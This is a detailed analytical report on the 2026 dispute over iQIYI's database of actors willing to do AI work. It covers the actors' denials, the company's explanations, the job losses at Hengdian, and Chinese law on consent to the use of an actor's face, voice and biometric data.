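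The denials are good evidence against the story that all these stars had signed over the rights to their likenesses. They are much weaker evidence that iQIYI listed people without asking, because showing that would require a performer who was on the list and denied having agreed to be there. Chen is the only named actor who might fit.

### Chen Zheyuan

iQIYI named Chen, as City News Service and Wallstreetcn both reported. Yet Ario (2026), in *iQIYI AI Artist Database*, an article for the fan-news site Layar Hijau, wrote that Chen's team was "among the first to issue a clarification" that he had given no permission. The June repost on Sina also lists his team among those who denied signing.

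The evidence for the denial by Chen's team is thin. Neither text quotes it or identifies the account that posted it, and the two differ on the order of the denials. The June repost says Zhang's studio went first and mentions Chen's team last. Ario's follow-up, *iQIYI Addresses Actor List Rumors, Clarifies "100 AI Artist" Database*, still includes Chen among the names circulating online but attributes the denials only to representatives of "several of the actors".

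The better reports don't include Chen among the actors who denied signing. Tonight News quotes statements for Zhang, Li and Wang. Wu and the Jiangnan Metropolis Daily name those three and Yu. The Jiangnan Metropolis Daily's omission is the most telling, because it had just listed Chen among the performers iQIYI announced. A denial from him would have been a bigger story than one from Li, whom it had not listed. The overnight corrections don't mention Chen either, and on Tuesday City News Service still listed him as a member of the database.

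Chen was therefore almost certainly in the database, and his team probably did not issue the denial that Ario describes. The second conclusion is less certain because the newspapers could easily have missed a short post from a liaison account.

Even a real denial need not contradict iQIYI. If Chen's team had told the company that he was open to AI projects, the team could still truthfully say that he had authorised nobody to use his face or voice. The accounts would conflict only if his team had denied agreeing to the listing, and neither Ario nor the Sina repost reports that it did.

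### Performers who did not object

Liu also named Ma Su, Cheng Taishen, Zeng Shunxi, Fang Zhuren and Jiang Long, but no report of the denials lists any of them as objecting. The same is true of the actor Cheng Lei, although the evidence that iQIYI named him is weaker. He appears in both Sina lists and in Layar Hijau's early report, but not in City News Service's list.

After mentioning Chen, Cheng Lei and Zeng, Ario writes that "representatives of the mentioned actors" denied giving permission. Read literally, that covers all three, but when he later identifies whose teams had spoken, Chen is the only one of the three he names.

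Silence from the other listed performers doesn't confirm that they had agreed to anything. Those who were content to be listed had good reason to keep quiet while fans were attacking the list. Those who were unhappy about it may not have wanted to embarrass a company that commissions and buys dramas. Others may have said nothing because their teams were still working out what they had agreed to.

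Some performers may have had less freedom to object. The commentary on Sina claims that many of the 117 belong to iQIYI's own talent agencies, which it names as 果然娱乐, 超级向上 and 德漾娱乐, and would have found it hard to refuse. It gives no count or source. The claim about the agencies fits the "deep collaborative partnerships" in the announcement, and anyone with the full list and the agencies' rosters could check it, but the claim about pressure is a guess.

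If the commentary is right about the agencies, though, an agency that iQIYI owns could have put its performers forward. iQIYI could then say that everyone on the list had consented, even if some of the performers had barely discussed it.

None of the April reports quotes a listed performer confirming that they had joined or welcoming the idea. A clear case of actors agreeing to AI work came in September with iQIYI's all-AI web drama *不羡鸳鸯只羡仙*, whose leads had authorised digital doubles of themselves. According to a Sina article on the series, iQIYI limits each authorisation to one project and one role, so the leads' permission would not extend to another drama. The article still describes more than 100 performers as having "signed" with the database.

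## iQIYI's explanation: willing to talk, not yet authorised

iQIYI gave two answers to the denials. About the performers in its database, the company said that they had agreed only to discuss AI work, and that any use of their faces or voices would need a separate deal. About Zhang Ruoyun, Yu Hewei and Wang Churan, it said that they were not in the database at all. Jiang, Wu and Zhang Yushuo of Yicai all report the point about willingness straight after the denials and leave out the point about the three actors. This makes iQIYI look as if it was telling Zhang Ruoyun that he had misunderstood his own listing, when it was actually telling the public that he had no listing.

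### The replies of 20 and 21 April

Liu Wenfeng and Gong Yu both replied on Monday 20 April, as did iQIYI on Weibo, though the order isn't clear. Liu told AFP there was a "misunderstanding". "We are not currently licensing the likeness of actors," he said, adding that Nadou Pro was instead helping creators and actors to "more quickly establish connections".

Liu was speaking for iQIYI, so his sentence does not rule out an outside creator licensing an actor's face through the platform. He also said "currently", so iQIYI could still start doing so itself. That is a realistic possibility because, according to its English release, iQIYI also develops content in its own AI studios, which might want actors too.

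Gong told the business news organisation CBN that afternoon that the listed performers had expressed willingness to take part in AI production but had not agreed to any particular project. He also said that some of the actors in the news were not in the database. theHive.Asia reports that he was referring to "the names mentioned by some media outlets", which is too broad, since the media had also named Ma Su and Chen Zheyuan, whom iQIYI had announced. GMT8 Press reports that he was referring to artists "like Zhang Ruoyun and Yu Hewei". He presumably meant the actors who had objected. KrASIA's *iQiyi CEO clarifies AI artist policy* summarises his position as a rule that actors must authorise each project separately, as they do when they sign to make an ordinary film.

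In a written statement quoted by theHive.Asia, apparently the one from Monday, iQIYI said that joining the database showed a "willingness to engage with AI-powered film and television projects". Taking part in a specific project or playing a specific role would require "separate negotiation and authorisation", which the company compared to live-action work.

Early on Tuesday, iQIYI added that it had put nobody in the database without consent. On Monday people were asking whether iQIYI had licensed a hundred faces. After the studios spoke, people also wanted to know whether it had listed actors without asking them, so the addition makes sense.

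The wording about projects also changed slightly. As City News Service quotes Tuesday's statement, whether and how an artist takes part is "subject to separate negotiations", with no mention of authorisation. In Zhang Yushuo's much stricter paraphrase of the same day's clarification, nobody could use a performer's face or voice in a project until the two sides had negotiated and signed a contract for that project. Some of these differences probably come from translation. But an actor would much prefer the strict version, because people can negotiate for weeks without anyone giving permission.

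### The stages of agreement

iQIYI's replies imply a sequence that runs from a vague interest in AI work to a finished show. The company described the early stages fairly clearly. It said little about the later ones, so some of the entries below follow from how producers make a digital double.

| Stage | What the performer has agreed to | What the performer has not agreed to | Did iQIYI describe it? |
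|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in AI work | Hearing about possible projects | A public listing, or any project | Yes, as "willingness" |
| Listing | Appearing in the database, where creators can find the performer's team | Any role, fee, or use of face or voice | Yes |
| Negotiation over a role | Considering one offer | The role itself | Yes |
| Signed project contract | One role in one project, on stated terms | Anything outside those terms, such as a sequel | Yes |
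| Collection of data | Supplying the photographs, recordings or footage that the contract covers | Keeping or reusing the files for other work | No |
| Approval of shots | The shots the performer has approved | New shots, or later changes to old ones | Briefly, by Liu |
| Release | Publication of the approved work | Use of the likeness in other works | No |

iQIYI treats the top two rows as one, since it takes a listing as proof of interest. But a performer might be happy for an agent to pass on the occasional AI offer and still not want to appear on a list that fans can see. After the reaction on Weibo, quite a few performers may have felt that way.

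In an invented example, an actress named Shen Lan plays supporting roles in costume dramas. In March her agent asks whether she would consider AI work, and she says she might, which does not yet give anyone permission to do anything. The agent then asks if iQIYI may list her, she says yes, and her name and photograph go into the database. iQIYI can now truthfully announce that she has joined, and she can truthfully tell a fan that she has not signed an AI authorisation.

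In June a creator wants Shen to play a fox spirit in an hour-long fantasy series and writes to her agent through the platform. To win her over, the creator would like to include a picture of her in costume, made by an image generator from a few publicity photographs. The strict version of iQIYI's rule forbids this because Shen hasn't signed anything. Under the looser version, it's unclear whether the creator can do it.

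Shen reads the script, asks the writer to cut two scenes, agrees a fee and signs for one role in one series. Li Ya, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told Jiang that at this point an actor's team should check for problems with the work's copyright and the values it promotes, as well as whether the actor is willing.

Shen then spends an afternoon being photographed and recording her voice. Before this, she could have walked away and left the creator with only pictures that were already public, but now somebody has files made to generate her likeness and voice. Li Zhenwu, a Shanghai lawyer, told AFP that once a platform trains models on an artist's image data, the risks of leaks and unauthorised further training are "difficult to eliminate". Shen's contract can forbid both, but neither she nor her agent can see what happens on someone else's servers. In its April replies, iQIYI did not explain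 who would keep such files or when they would have to delete them.

Liu said that the actor would have to confirm everything, including which shot. If this means approving every finished shot, it is more practical than it sounds. An hour of drama with a new shot every four seconds has 900 shots. Even if Shen appeared in all of them and spent half a minute on each, she would need seven and a half hours, plus time to review any shots the creator had to redo. That is much less than the months she would spend on a set. But Liu may have meant only that Shen would approve a list of planned scenes in advance, in which case she would know what her double was going to do but not how it would look.

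The series comes out, does well, and the creator wants a second season. By iQIYI's account, Shen is back at the negotiation stage and can refuse. But the creator may still have the files from the first season and could make the new episodes without her.

iQIYI's comparison with live action fails here because a crew can't film an actor who hasn't agreed to a role, whereas an AI creator can carry on without that agreement. So the order of negotiation can be the same as for an ordinary drama, as iQIYI says, but the actor depends far more on the other side keeping its word.

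### How well the explanation fits

iQIYI did not invent the project-by-project model to get out of trouble. In City News Service's report of the announcement, Liu was already expecting creators to discuss terms with each performer's team, and there would be little left to discuss if the performers had licensed their likenesses in advance. Gong reportedly drew the same distinction on stage between willingness and authorisation, although only Wallstreetcn has the remark. That outlet is harsh about iQIYI's motives and its handling of the public, yet it too concluded that much of the anger rested on "information asymmetry".

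iQIYI also has a fair point that casting directories normally list actors who have not agreed to any particular role, and nobody considers this dishonest. If its database was a list of actors open to AI offers, "joined" accurately described what those actors had done.

The word "signed" seems to have come from reporters, so it is less of a problem for iQIYI than one might expect. The company did not say how it recorded each performer's willingness. An agent might have mentioned it on the phone, or the performer might have signed a form. If there was a form, "signed" was literally correct but misleading about what the form allowed. iQIYI could clear this up by publishing a blank copy, which wouldn't reveal anything about any individual.

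Wu reports that critics objected to the company's language, arguing that "signed" and "onboarded" blurred the line between interest and formal authorisation. Their objection is stronger for "onboarded", which is close to the Chinese verb iQIYI used, but the context of the announcement supports them better. RADII reports that Liu presented the project as a production aid that would reduce the need for actors to attend every shoot. An actor can only miss a shoot and still appear in the scene if a digital double takes their place. People therefore heard about a product that would need licensed faces, saw a list of famous actors, and were told that those actors had joined. It was reasonable for them to conclude that iQIYI had the licences.

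Even if Gong made the remark in the hall, it does not fully answer this, because most people never heard the speech. They saw the number and the names, and iQIYI could easily have attached "open to offers" to both. It may have left the phrase out because it would have made the announcement less impressive.

Tuesday's assurance about consent is harder to assess. It covers all 117 people on the list, so a single performer who could show that nobody had asked them would disprove it. No such performer has come forward, but this is only weak evidence for the assurance because listed performers might have many reasons to stay quiet. iQIYI offered no documents to support it.

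iQIYI's assurance that everybody in the database had agreed to be there is also vague. The company did not specify whether the performer or an agent gave consent, or whether the consent covered a public announcement as well as an entry on the platform. And the assurance applies only to the database, so it could still be true if an employee had put the wrong face on a conference slide.

### Possible causes of the mismatch

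For Zhang Ruoyun, Yu and Wang, the most likely explanation is that somebody named them by mistake. The overnight corrections that GMT8 Press reported support this, and City News Service blames some of the denials on unverified online lists. Tonboriday's list looks like one of these. It puts Yu and Wang, who were not members, alongside performers whom iQIYI had named. It also adds Wang Yuwen and Zhai Xiaowen, who are not in the other published accounts of the announcement, but they may well have been among the 117, so their inclusion isn't evidence of a mistake.

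The Yicai count is also weak evidence that neither Zhang Ruoyun nor Yu was on the platform. Zhang Yushuo's article discusses both actors' denials and gives the total of 117 from a review of the platform, but it doesn't report finding either actor there, which would have been its most newsworthy detail. iQIYI could have deleted them before the review, but then Gong would have told CBN something that any user of the platform might have been able to disprove with a screenshot.

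Two texts suggest otherwise. 新浪网's item, based on a video from the hall, reports that the presenter named all three, and the June repost on Sina reports that their names appeared on the big screen. Both are weak sources because of how they were put together, but a clear recording could still prove them right. It would also show who was to blame. If a reporter copied a fan's list, that was an ordinary mistake. But if iQIYI displayed the names, it told an audience of business partners that three stars had joined when they hadn't, and then let the media take responsibility for the correction.

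**An agency may also have agreed to a listing** that the actor's studio did not regard as authorisation. Ario reports that actors would make their decisions alongside their teams or agencies, which would make this kind of confusion easy. One person in an office could agree to the listing, and a colleague asked about AI authorisations a month later could check the contracts and truthfully say there were none.

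No agency has said it agreed to a listing on an actor's behalf, and no studio has complained that an agency did. The theory also fits badly with the best-known denials. If Zhang Ruoyun's agency had put him forward, iQIYI could have said so, which would have been a simple and fairly effective defence. Instead it said he wasn't listed. An agency mix-up could explain Chen's case, since iQIYI did list him, but only if his team really issued the denial that Ario attributes to it, which is doubtful.

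The remaining possibility is that iQIYI overstated its position. It had a motive. Wallstreetcn argues that the company wanted to impress investors ahead of its planned Hong Kong listing, and used a pitch written for them on an audience that included fans. A hundred actors who had "joined" would impress investors more than a hundred who might be willing to talk. Wu also reports that iQIYI promoted the library as a "compliant" way to make AI film and television. That would be an odd claim if no actors had yet given permission, unless the company was describing what it planned to build.

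The English release, which foreign investors were the most likely to read, leaves out the hundred performers. This is some evidence against deliberate exaggeration, since a company that wanted to sell investors on a hundred licensed stars would surely have mentioned them. But the release is dated 21 April, so iQIYI may have removed the figure after the row started. The slides and the presenter's script would show whether iQIYI falsely described the hundred as "authorised" or said only that they had "joined", which was true but which it should have expected people to misread.

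The evidence favours the milder version, together with a mistake about the three actors. iQIYI probably had a real list of people who were open to AI work, and announced it in terms that suggested they had agreed to more. Then other names got attached to it. The overstatement and the mistaken names made each other worse. If iQIYI had announced only that a hundred performers were willing to hear offers, Zhang Ruoyun would hardly have needed lawyers to respond to a false rumour that he was one of them.

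## Why viewers objected, and what is known about actors' jobs

Many viewers disliked the plan itself, largely because they thought it would take work from actors, so correcting the names did not end the dispute. Actors in short dramas were already losing work by April, for reasons that had little to do with iQIYI.

### The reaction on Weibo

While "iQIYI went nuts" led Weibo's trending list on 20 April, one user asked in a post quoted by AFP, if actors all became AI, "what warmth will these works of literature and art have?" RADII found many jokes, but also a user who took the plan to mean that "capitalists don't need so many real people living in this world". Gong's "intangible cultural heritage" remark made things worse. None of the coverage quotes a post in favour. Some probably existed, since AI dramas were already drawing large audiences, but reporters writing about outrage tend to look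 for outraged posts.

The trending ranking shows that a lot of people noticed the dispute, but not what share of them objected. A fan who opened the topic to find out whether Zhang Ruoyun had signed counted as much as someone who was furious or someone who thought the fuss was silly. The ranking also doesn't show whether anyone cancelled a subscription or what viewers who don't use Weibo thought. A survey could, but nobody seems to have published one of audiences or performers.

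The hostility predated the confusion over iQIYI's list. When Yaoke Media unveiled its two AI actors in March, many users said they did not want to watch AI act, according to *AI演员撞脸多位明星* (2026), an item on the portal NetEase.

### The share price

GMT Eight's *iQIYI's AI Drama Faces Backlash Over Industry Dynamics* (2026) reports that the row sent iQIYI's shares down more than 5% on 21 April. That figure is about right. MarketBeat's automated alert, *iQIYI (NASDAQ:IQ) Stock Price Down 5.4%*, shows the shares falling from $1.40 at Monday's close to $1.325 around midday on Tuesday. But it also gives the day's low as $1.34, which is higher than that midday price, so the fall may have been nearer 4%.

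The timing doesn't fit GMT Eight's explanation. Midday in Beijing is midnight in New York, so when American trading opened on Monday, the topic had been at the top of Weibo for hours and the first actors had issued denials. iQIYI's shares slipped only from $1.41, the Friday close listed by AlphaQuery, to $1.40 that day.

iQIYI's shares fell on Tuesday, when other Chinese technology shares were falling too. Baidu, iQIYI's largest shareholder, and Alibaba each lost about 3%, according to two rather weak machine-written notes, *Baidu slides as U.S.-listed China tech weakens and impairment worries linger* (2026) and *Alibaba ADRs slide 3% as China tech sells off* (2026). iQIYI's shares fell a couple of percentage points more than that, but they can move that much without any scandal. MarketBeat recorded a fall of about 6.2% on 9 March, six weeks before the announcement.

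The rest of the week fits GMT Eight's account better. The shares closed at $1.20 on Thursday and hit a 52-week low on Friday, according to MarketBeat. By 28 April they were at $1.11 on Google Finance, a fifth below their price on the day of the conference. One bad day for the sector can't explain that fall. The dispute may have contributed, but investors had also just learned that iQIYI was rebuilding itself around outside creators, and they may have expected the poor first-quarter results it later reported. Comparing iQIYI's price with an index of similar companies over the whole week would help separate these causes.

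### The objections and the replies

Some of the anger was about consent. iQIYI replied that an actor has to agree to each project separately, which is a good answer for performers who are able to refuse. The film critic Tan Fei told Cover News, in *知名演员授权AI数字人脸使用权* (2026), that top stars can license one project at a time with clear limits, while newcomers often sign cheap long-term or even permanent deals for a chance to appear on screen. Both groups have legally consented, but a per-project rule on iQIYI's platform does not protect a newcomer who has already sold the rights to their face elsewhere.

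Users also worried about jobs, and Jiang reports that many asked whether AI performers could replace actors altogether. Gong answered that AI supports creators, and for some people it clearly does. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a team of three, all born after 2000, whose monster thriller *The Inverse Zone* drew more than a million likes for each of its first three episodes. One of them said live action had been too expensive for small teams. Xinhua's *One keystroke, a new career* (2026) profiles a former rail safety officer who now runs an AI video business.

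These anecdotes are about people who succeeded, and few do. Global Times' *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) reports that about 490,000 short dramas came out in the first nine months of 2026, about 15 times the 2025 total. One executive estimated 0.5% of them became hits.

The article also gives a projection of just over 120 billion yuan for the industry's national output in 2026, while the magazine 新民周刊 (2026) puts the 2025 market at more than 100 billion. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, the market grew by about a fifth while the number of titles grew at least fifteenfold, so the average title brought in less than a tenth of what it did before. Even producers who had cut costs by 90% would be slightly worse off on average.

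Another, simpler problem with Gong's argument is that the creators he wants to help are mostly not the actors viewers were worried about. A young director who can finally afford to make a series creates work for extras only if the series uses human extras.

Guo Yanmin, a professor at the Communication University of China, told Jiang that AI was unlikely to replace actors fully, because actors draw on years of life experience and their own values to interpret a role. He said that when a producer puts a star's face and voice on a generated character, only a "shell" of the actor remains, and viewers are watching the production team's interpretation. He thought audiences might therefore prefer real acting even when the AI version looked highly realistic. He considered AI better suited to science fiction, fantasy, historical and animation-style work than to realistic drama, and said it was too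 early to judge the database.

AI has not fully replaced an actress who used to work every week and now works once a month, but she may still have to find another job.

Guo's argument also supports the complaint that AI performances lack human feeling. The argument seems about right for a digital double whose face is generated from a few photographs. It is less convincing when the face is animated from a filmed performance, because someone did interpret the role, even if it wasn't the star. People also cry at cartoons, so a character can move an audience without having a living face.

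Viewers can dislike AI acting and actors can still lose work to it, because a drama that costs a fraction as much to make can survive on a fraction of the audience. Some viewers also like AI dramas. Oksana, a 26-year-old actress interviewed in *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), lost nearly all her short-drama work to AI but is now "obsessed" with watching AI dramas, which she leaves playing as she falls asleep. Losing that work gives her little reason to flatter the technology, though she is only one viewer.

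The last objection was that **subscribers** would be paying for cheaper programmes. The best reply is that people pay for the show rather than its budget, and Gong promised to keep making a few headline productions. The first quarter of 2026 ended before the announcement, so its results give only a baseline, and they show no sign of savings. According to Stocktwits' *IQ's Q1 Report Fails To Cheer Investors*, revenue fell 13% to 6.23 billion yuan, while content costs fell only 1% to 3.74 billion, or 60% of revenue, up from about 53% a year earlier. Subscribers will have a stronger case if iQIYI spends less on content without lowering their fees.

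### Work at Hengdian

Most of the evidence on acting jobs comes from the Hengdian studios, where short-drama production had boomed. Yicai's *AI冲击下的横店* (2026) reports that 4,016 short-drama crews started work there in 2025, up 237.5%, which implies about 1,190 in 2024. In Caixin's *横店人聚散* (2026), the actor Zhang Xiaoming said 2025 was "not a normal year". He was so tired riding home from a set one night that he hit a roadside barrier.

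The boom ended after the Spring Festival in February. Caixin, citing the complex's data, reports that the number of short-drama crews filming each week fell from nearly 60 in October 2025 to about 20 a year later. A director working there gave Yicai a similar estimate of a 60–70% drop. Sina Finance's *横店短剧剧组缩水近八成* (2026) reports a steeper fall, from 150 crews in August 2025 to 33 in May 2026. Caixin's comparison is better because it uses the same month in both years.

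Yicai reports that Hengdian received 1,499 short-drama crews by the end of May 2026, down at least 50% from a year earlier. The size of that drop, though widely available, looks wrong. It would mean that about 3,000 of the 4,016 crews in 2025 had started by the end of May, leaving only about 1,000 for the rest of a year in which the sets were still packed in autumn. The 1,499 crews average 300 a month, a tenth below the 2025 average, and already exceed the total for 2024. Most likely, January was very busy and the following months were much worse.

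Counts of live-action releases are a better guide to lost work than AI's share of short dramas nationally. DataEye told Yicai that Douyin had 5,161 new live-action dramas running in February, a little over 2,800 in May and more than 1,000 in June. Some of the spring releases were leftover stock, so filming had probably fallen before releases did. Nationally, AI accounted for about 122,000 of the 128,000 short dramas released in the first quarter, or 95%, but it could have reached that share without any live-action crews shutting down.

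Pay fell too. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the state broadcaster CCTV, and *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (央广网, 2026) gives rates for featured extras, who play small parts.

| Who | Earlier pay | Pay in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading actors | Not given | Down more than 50% by July | CCTV, in Chen |
| Mid-tier actors | Not given | Down more than 80% on average by July | CCTV, in Chen |
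| Featured extras at Hengdian | Up to 600 yuan a day | 300 yuan a day | 央广网 |
| Extras in modern dramas | Above 100 yuan a day | As low as 90 yuan a day | Sina Finance |
| One director (anecdote) | 5,000–6,000 yuan a day | 2,000–3,000 yuan a day | Yicai |

Leading actors had more pay to lose than extras. In late 2023, 新民周刊 found them earning 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day, and by 2025 one big production was paying 70,000. Half of that would still be far above the 2023 rate, whereas an extra earning 90 yuan a day has no such margin.

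The number of people who lost their jobs is unknown. *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a Peking University study, estimates that short dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, for a total of 36.85 million working days. That averages about 53 days each, so many of these jobs must have been occasional work. There is no comparable estimate for 2026.

Individual stories suggest where some of the actors went. Luo Xinyuan, who is 21, came to Hengdian to film short dramas and since May has played a martial-arts heroine for tourists there. She told Chen she feels more secure now that she isn't always worrying about the next job. In peak season she works nearly 13 hours a day, about as long as the workdays Gong said AI would spare actors.

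### AI or tighter budgets

Producers could save money by switching to AI. An industry insider told Sina Finance that an 80-episode modern drama costs about 500,000 yuan to film at Hengdian and about 150,000 to make with AI. But 央广网 found several companies that had tried AI and decided the low cost was an illusion. The same settings produced different pictures each time, so staff had to keep generating shots until they got a usable one, and the faces were stiff. Some of these companies went back to filming 90% of each new drama with real people.

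Caixin attributes the empty sets to both AI and shrinking investment. Yin Jiaxuan, an actor who now takes more work at tourist attractions, told Jiang Li that AI was only one cause, along with a wider fall in investment and changes in platform policies (*China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*, 2026).

The two causes are hard to separate even in a single case. Xu Peng made nearly ten short dramas between July 2025 and the Spring Festival, and a production company had told him to expect two more, but he heard nothing further. According to 新民周刊, the company had laid off staff, cut more than half of its live-action projects and moved several scripts to AI. Xu went back to selling vegetables in his home town, as he had done between jobs before. A company short of money might have cancelled those scripts anyway, or it might have filmed them if AI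 hadn't been available.

The pattern across Hengdian suggests that AI is a more likely cause than budgets, at least for short dramas. If budgets were the only cause, large productions should have suffered too, but the director who spoke to Yicai said that big crews were still coming while small ones had largely disappeared. The collapse also came just as the video tools improved. However, the account of the crews is one director's impression, and small producers may have run out of money first. AI can also reduce work before it replaces anyone. Another director told Yicai he had little to do for over a month early in the year because producers were waiting to see what would happen to the market.

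An actress told 央广网 that live-action filming had begun to pick up in June. Any recovery was small, since Caixin's October count was still only a third of the previous year's. 新民周刊's *AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？* (2026) also found far fewer crews that summer, but concluded that the industry did not yet face a simple choice between people and AI.

### Stars and extras

People already want to see well-known actors' faces, and producers can't legally generate those faces with AI for free. These actors can sell the use of their faces one project at a time, or refuse and keep filming. Producers rarely choose extras for their faces, so they can use AI-generated faces instead.

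Costs have a similar effect. Cover News describes a drama called *乱春*, whose makers filmed real actors in dialogue and emotional scenes and used AI for backgrounds, effects, large-scale scenes and extras. It had 45 to 50 episodes, took four or five days to shoot and cost under 150,000 yuan, about the same as Sina Finance's estimate for a longer AI-assisted drama. So a producer can save most of the money and still employ a few leading actors, while extras are among the first to be replaced.

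CCTV found that pay had fallen more for mid-level actors than for leads, possibly because mid-level actors are the most exposed. They cost more than extras but bring few fans of their own. Li Xiaolong, a young actor, said in China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) that work had become harder to get for anyone without a strong personal following, including day jobs that used to pay over 1,000 yuan.

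Unknown actors also build a following through small parts. A newcomer who never gets those parts won't have a famous likeness to license, while an established actor can keep earning from a reputation made before 2026.

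## What Chinese law requires before an actor's face or voice is used

When iQIYI announced its database in April 2026, Chinese law already required an actor's consent before anyone made a digital double. Agreeing to appear on a casting list does not count as that consent. The law protects actors less after they sign a licence, because much then depends on the licence's wording and on files they can't see.

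### Portrait rights and voice

The basic rules are in the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since January 2021. Article 1018 gives everyone a portrait right, the right to control the making, use and publication of their own image. The image can be in any medium, as long as it identifies a specific person. An AI-generated face therefore counts if people recognise the actor, even if nobody copied it from a photograph.

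Whether the public recognises someone is a question of evidence. Li (2026), in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*, cites the lawyer Li Yunkai's view that viewers' comments under a video can help show this. Another lawyer, Lin Feiran, told China Youth Daily that a judge can decide obvious cases directly and use a forensic comparison for disputed ones. The test is hard to meet for people whose features are blended with those of others. Lin Xiyan, the AI actress who reminded viewers of three real ones, may not be recognisable enough as any of them.

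Article 1019 forbids making, using or publicising someone's image without consent, unless another law allows it, and specifically forbids faking an image with information technology. Because the ban covers making an image, a creator can break the rule without showing the result to anyone or earning money from it. The law that the Code replaced covered only uses for profit, which may be why some people still think that calling a video "non-commercial" makes it legal. Article 1020 has exceptions for uses such as news reporting, classroom teaching and private study, but an AI drama would be unlikely to fit any of them.

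The Code covers voices in a single sentence of Article 1023, which applies the portrait rules to them by analogy and left courts to work out what that meant for AI. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in what Newsgd describes as the country's first AI voice infringement case. A voice actress had made recordings for a company, which passed them to a software firm that used them to build a text-to-speech product. The court held that owning the copyright in the recordings did not give the company the right to let others make an AI version of her voice. An actor can likewise argue that consent to a recording does not include consent to a clone.

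An actor can license a likeness under Article 993, but Article 992 prevents anyone from waiving or transferring the underlying right. A contract that purports to sell an actor's face forever is at most a licence, and the Code has two rules on licences that favour the actor:

- If the parties disagree about what a clause on using the image means, Article 1021 requires the court to read it in the actor's favour.
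- If the contract has no clear duration, Article 1022 lets either side end it at any time with reasonable notice. If it does have one, the actor can still leave early for "just cause", but may have to compensate the other side.

### Biometric data and labels

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, adds a second consent requirement. Article 28 treats biometric data as sensitive, and Article 29 requires separate consent for handling it. This consent must be given specifically for that purpose, so a tick at the end of a general talent contract isn't enough. If the purpose changes, Article 14 requires new consent. Article 23 also requires separate consent before one company passes the data to another that will decide for itself how to use it, and the first company must tell the actor who the recipient is.

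A detailed face scan or a voiceprint is the clearest example of biometric data. On the usual reading, an ordinary publicity photograph becomes biometric data only when software extracts measurements that can identify the person. So a visual-effects house that scans an actor almost certainly needs separate consent, while a creator who uploads three press photos might argue that the consent requirement doesn't apply. The portrait right covers the photos either way.

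The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis, in force since 10 January 2023, regulate tools that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, which regulators call "deep synthesis". The law firm Han Kun thinks the provisions may cover short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual idols, and Nadou Pro would be hard to exclude. Under Article 14, a company that offers face or voice editing must prompt its users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. The company only has to give the prompt, so if it uses a tick-box, a user can easily get past it by lying.

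Rules in force since September 2025 also require visible or audible labels on AI content that might mislead people, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. For a video, the visible label has to appear at the start and near the player. Labelling doesn't replace consent, so a correctly labelled AI-generated drama starring Yi Yangqianxi would still need his permission.

### The court opinion of September 2026

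On the day of iQIYI's conference, the Supreme People's Court announced that it was drafting guidance on AI disputes (Cao, 2026, *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*). The court published the finished opinion on 7 September. Its 24 articles cover topics including face-swapping and self-driving cars.

The opinion guides judges in applying existing laws, but it is not itself a statute or a formal judicial interpretation, so judgments must still be based on those laws. China has no dedicated AI law, and according to Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026), the court did not settle questions on which it could not yet find consensus.

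Under Article 4, which covers faces and voices, courts should support people who sue because someone used AI to process their name or likeness without consent, generated a recognisable digital image, and used or publicised it. For faces, this mostly restates the Civil Code, but it is slightly narrower because the Code forbids even making the image without consent. An actor who discovers an unreleased digital double on a producer's computer should therefore rely on Article 1019 of the Code.

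The opinion adds more on voices. Under it, courts should find against someone who uses a person's voice as training material without consent, imitates its timbre, intonation and pronunciation, and produces synthetic speech that people can recognise as that person's. Before September, a voice actor had to base this claim on one sentence in the Code and a few judgments. But the opinion describes cases where the result is a recognisable voice, so it would not clearly cover someone who used an actor's recordings in a large training set if the model never sounded like the actor.

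Article 6 is less favourable to actors. It applies to personal information that people have published themselves or that is already lawfully public. Developers can generally use it to train models if the use stays within reasonable limits and the person has not clearly refused. If the training would significantly affect someone's rights, the developer needs consent. Courts should consider how sensitive the information is, whether the model needs it, and what the person could have expected when publishing it.

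This applies an existing rule in the Personal Information Protection Law to AI training. It probably allows a general video model to learn from millions of public photographs, including some of famous actors. A producer who fine-tunes a model on forty pictures of one actress to reproduce her face on demand would find it much harder to call that reasonable. It also gives actors a practical reason to publish an explicit refusal. The wording from Zhang Ruoyun's studio in April, "Have not signed any AI-related authorisation", denies a past agreement but doesn't clearly refuse training.

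Article 7 covers companies that provide generative AI services. If a model's output violates someone's personality rights, that person can notify the company, with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. The company is liable for the harm if it then fails to stop the output or take other suitable action promptly. If a user deliberately prompted the model to produce that output, the user is liable, and the company may be too if it ignored a notice. In such cases, the company is also expected to take measures such as blocking the prompts involved.

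iQIYI could be in several positions under these rules. As the operator of Nadou Pro, it provides an AI service and would normally have a chance to respond to a notice. As the platform that reviews and releases a finished drama, it has more opportunity to check the faces beforehand. And if one of its own studios made the drama, it would have to answer for the infringement as a producer. Article 3 bases liability on fault unless a statute provides otherwise, so the precautions a company took would matter in court.

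### Rules on digital humans

More specific rules were still in draft when iQIYI held its conference. On 3 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published proposed measures on "digital virtual human" services. Tang (2026) reports in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* that the public could comment until 6 May. The draft includes a separate-consent requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. MLex's *China proposes rules for digital virtual-human services* (2026) reports that the draft also requires providers to protect people's personality rights when using sensitive data for modelling and image generation.

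The draft apparently had not been finalised by early December. Its definition of a digital human is broad enough to cover an actor's double. As Huiye Law Offices explains, a digital human simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, interactivity or a personality, and can be driven by a real person or by a computer. It doesn't have to talk to the audience. It is less clear whether streaming a finished drama would count as providing a digital-human service, or whether the rules are meant for things like virtual shop assistants and livestream hosts.

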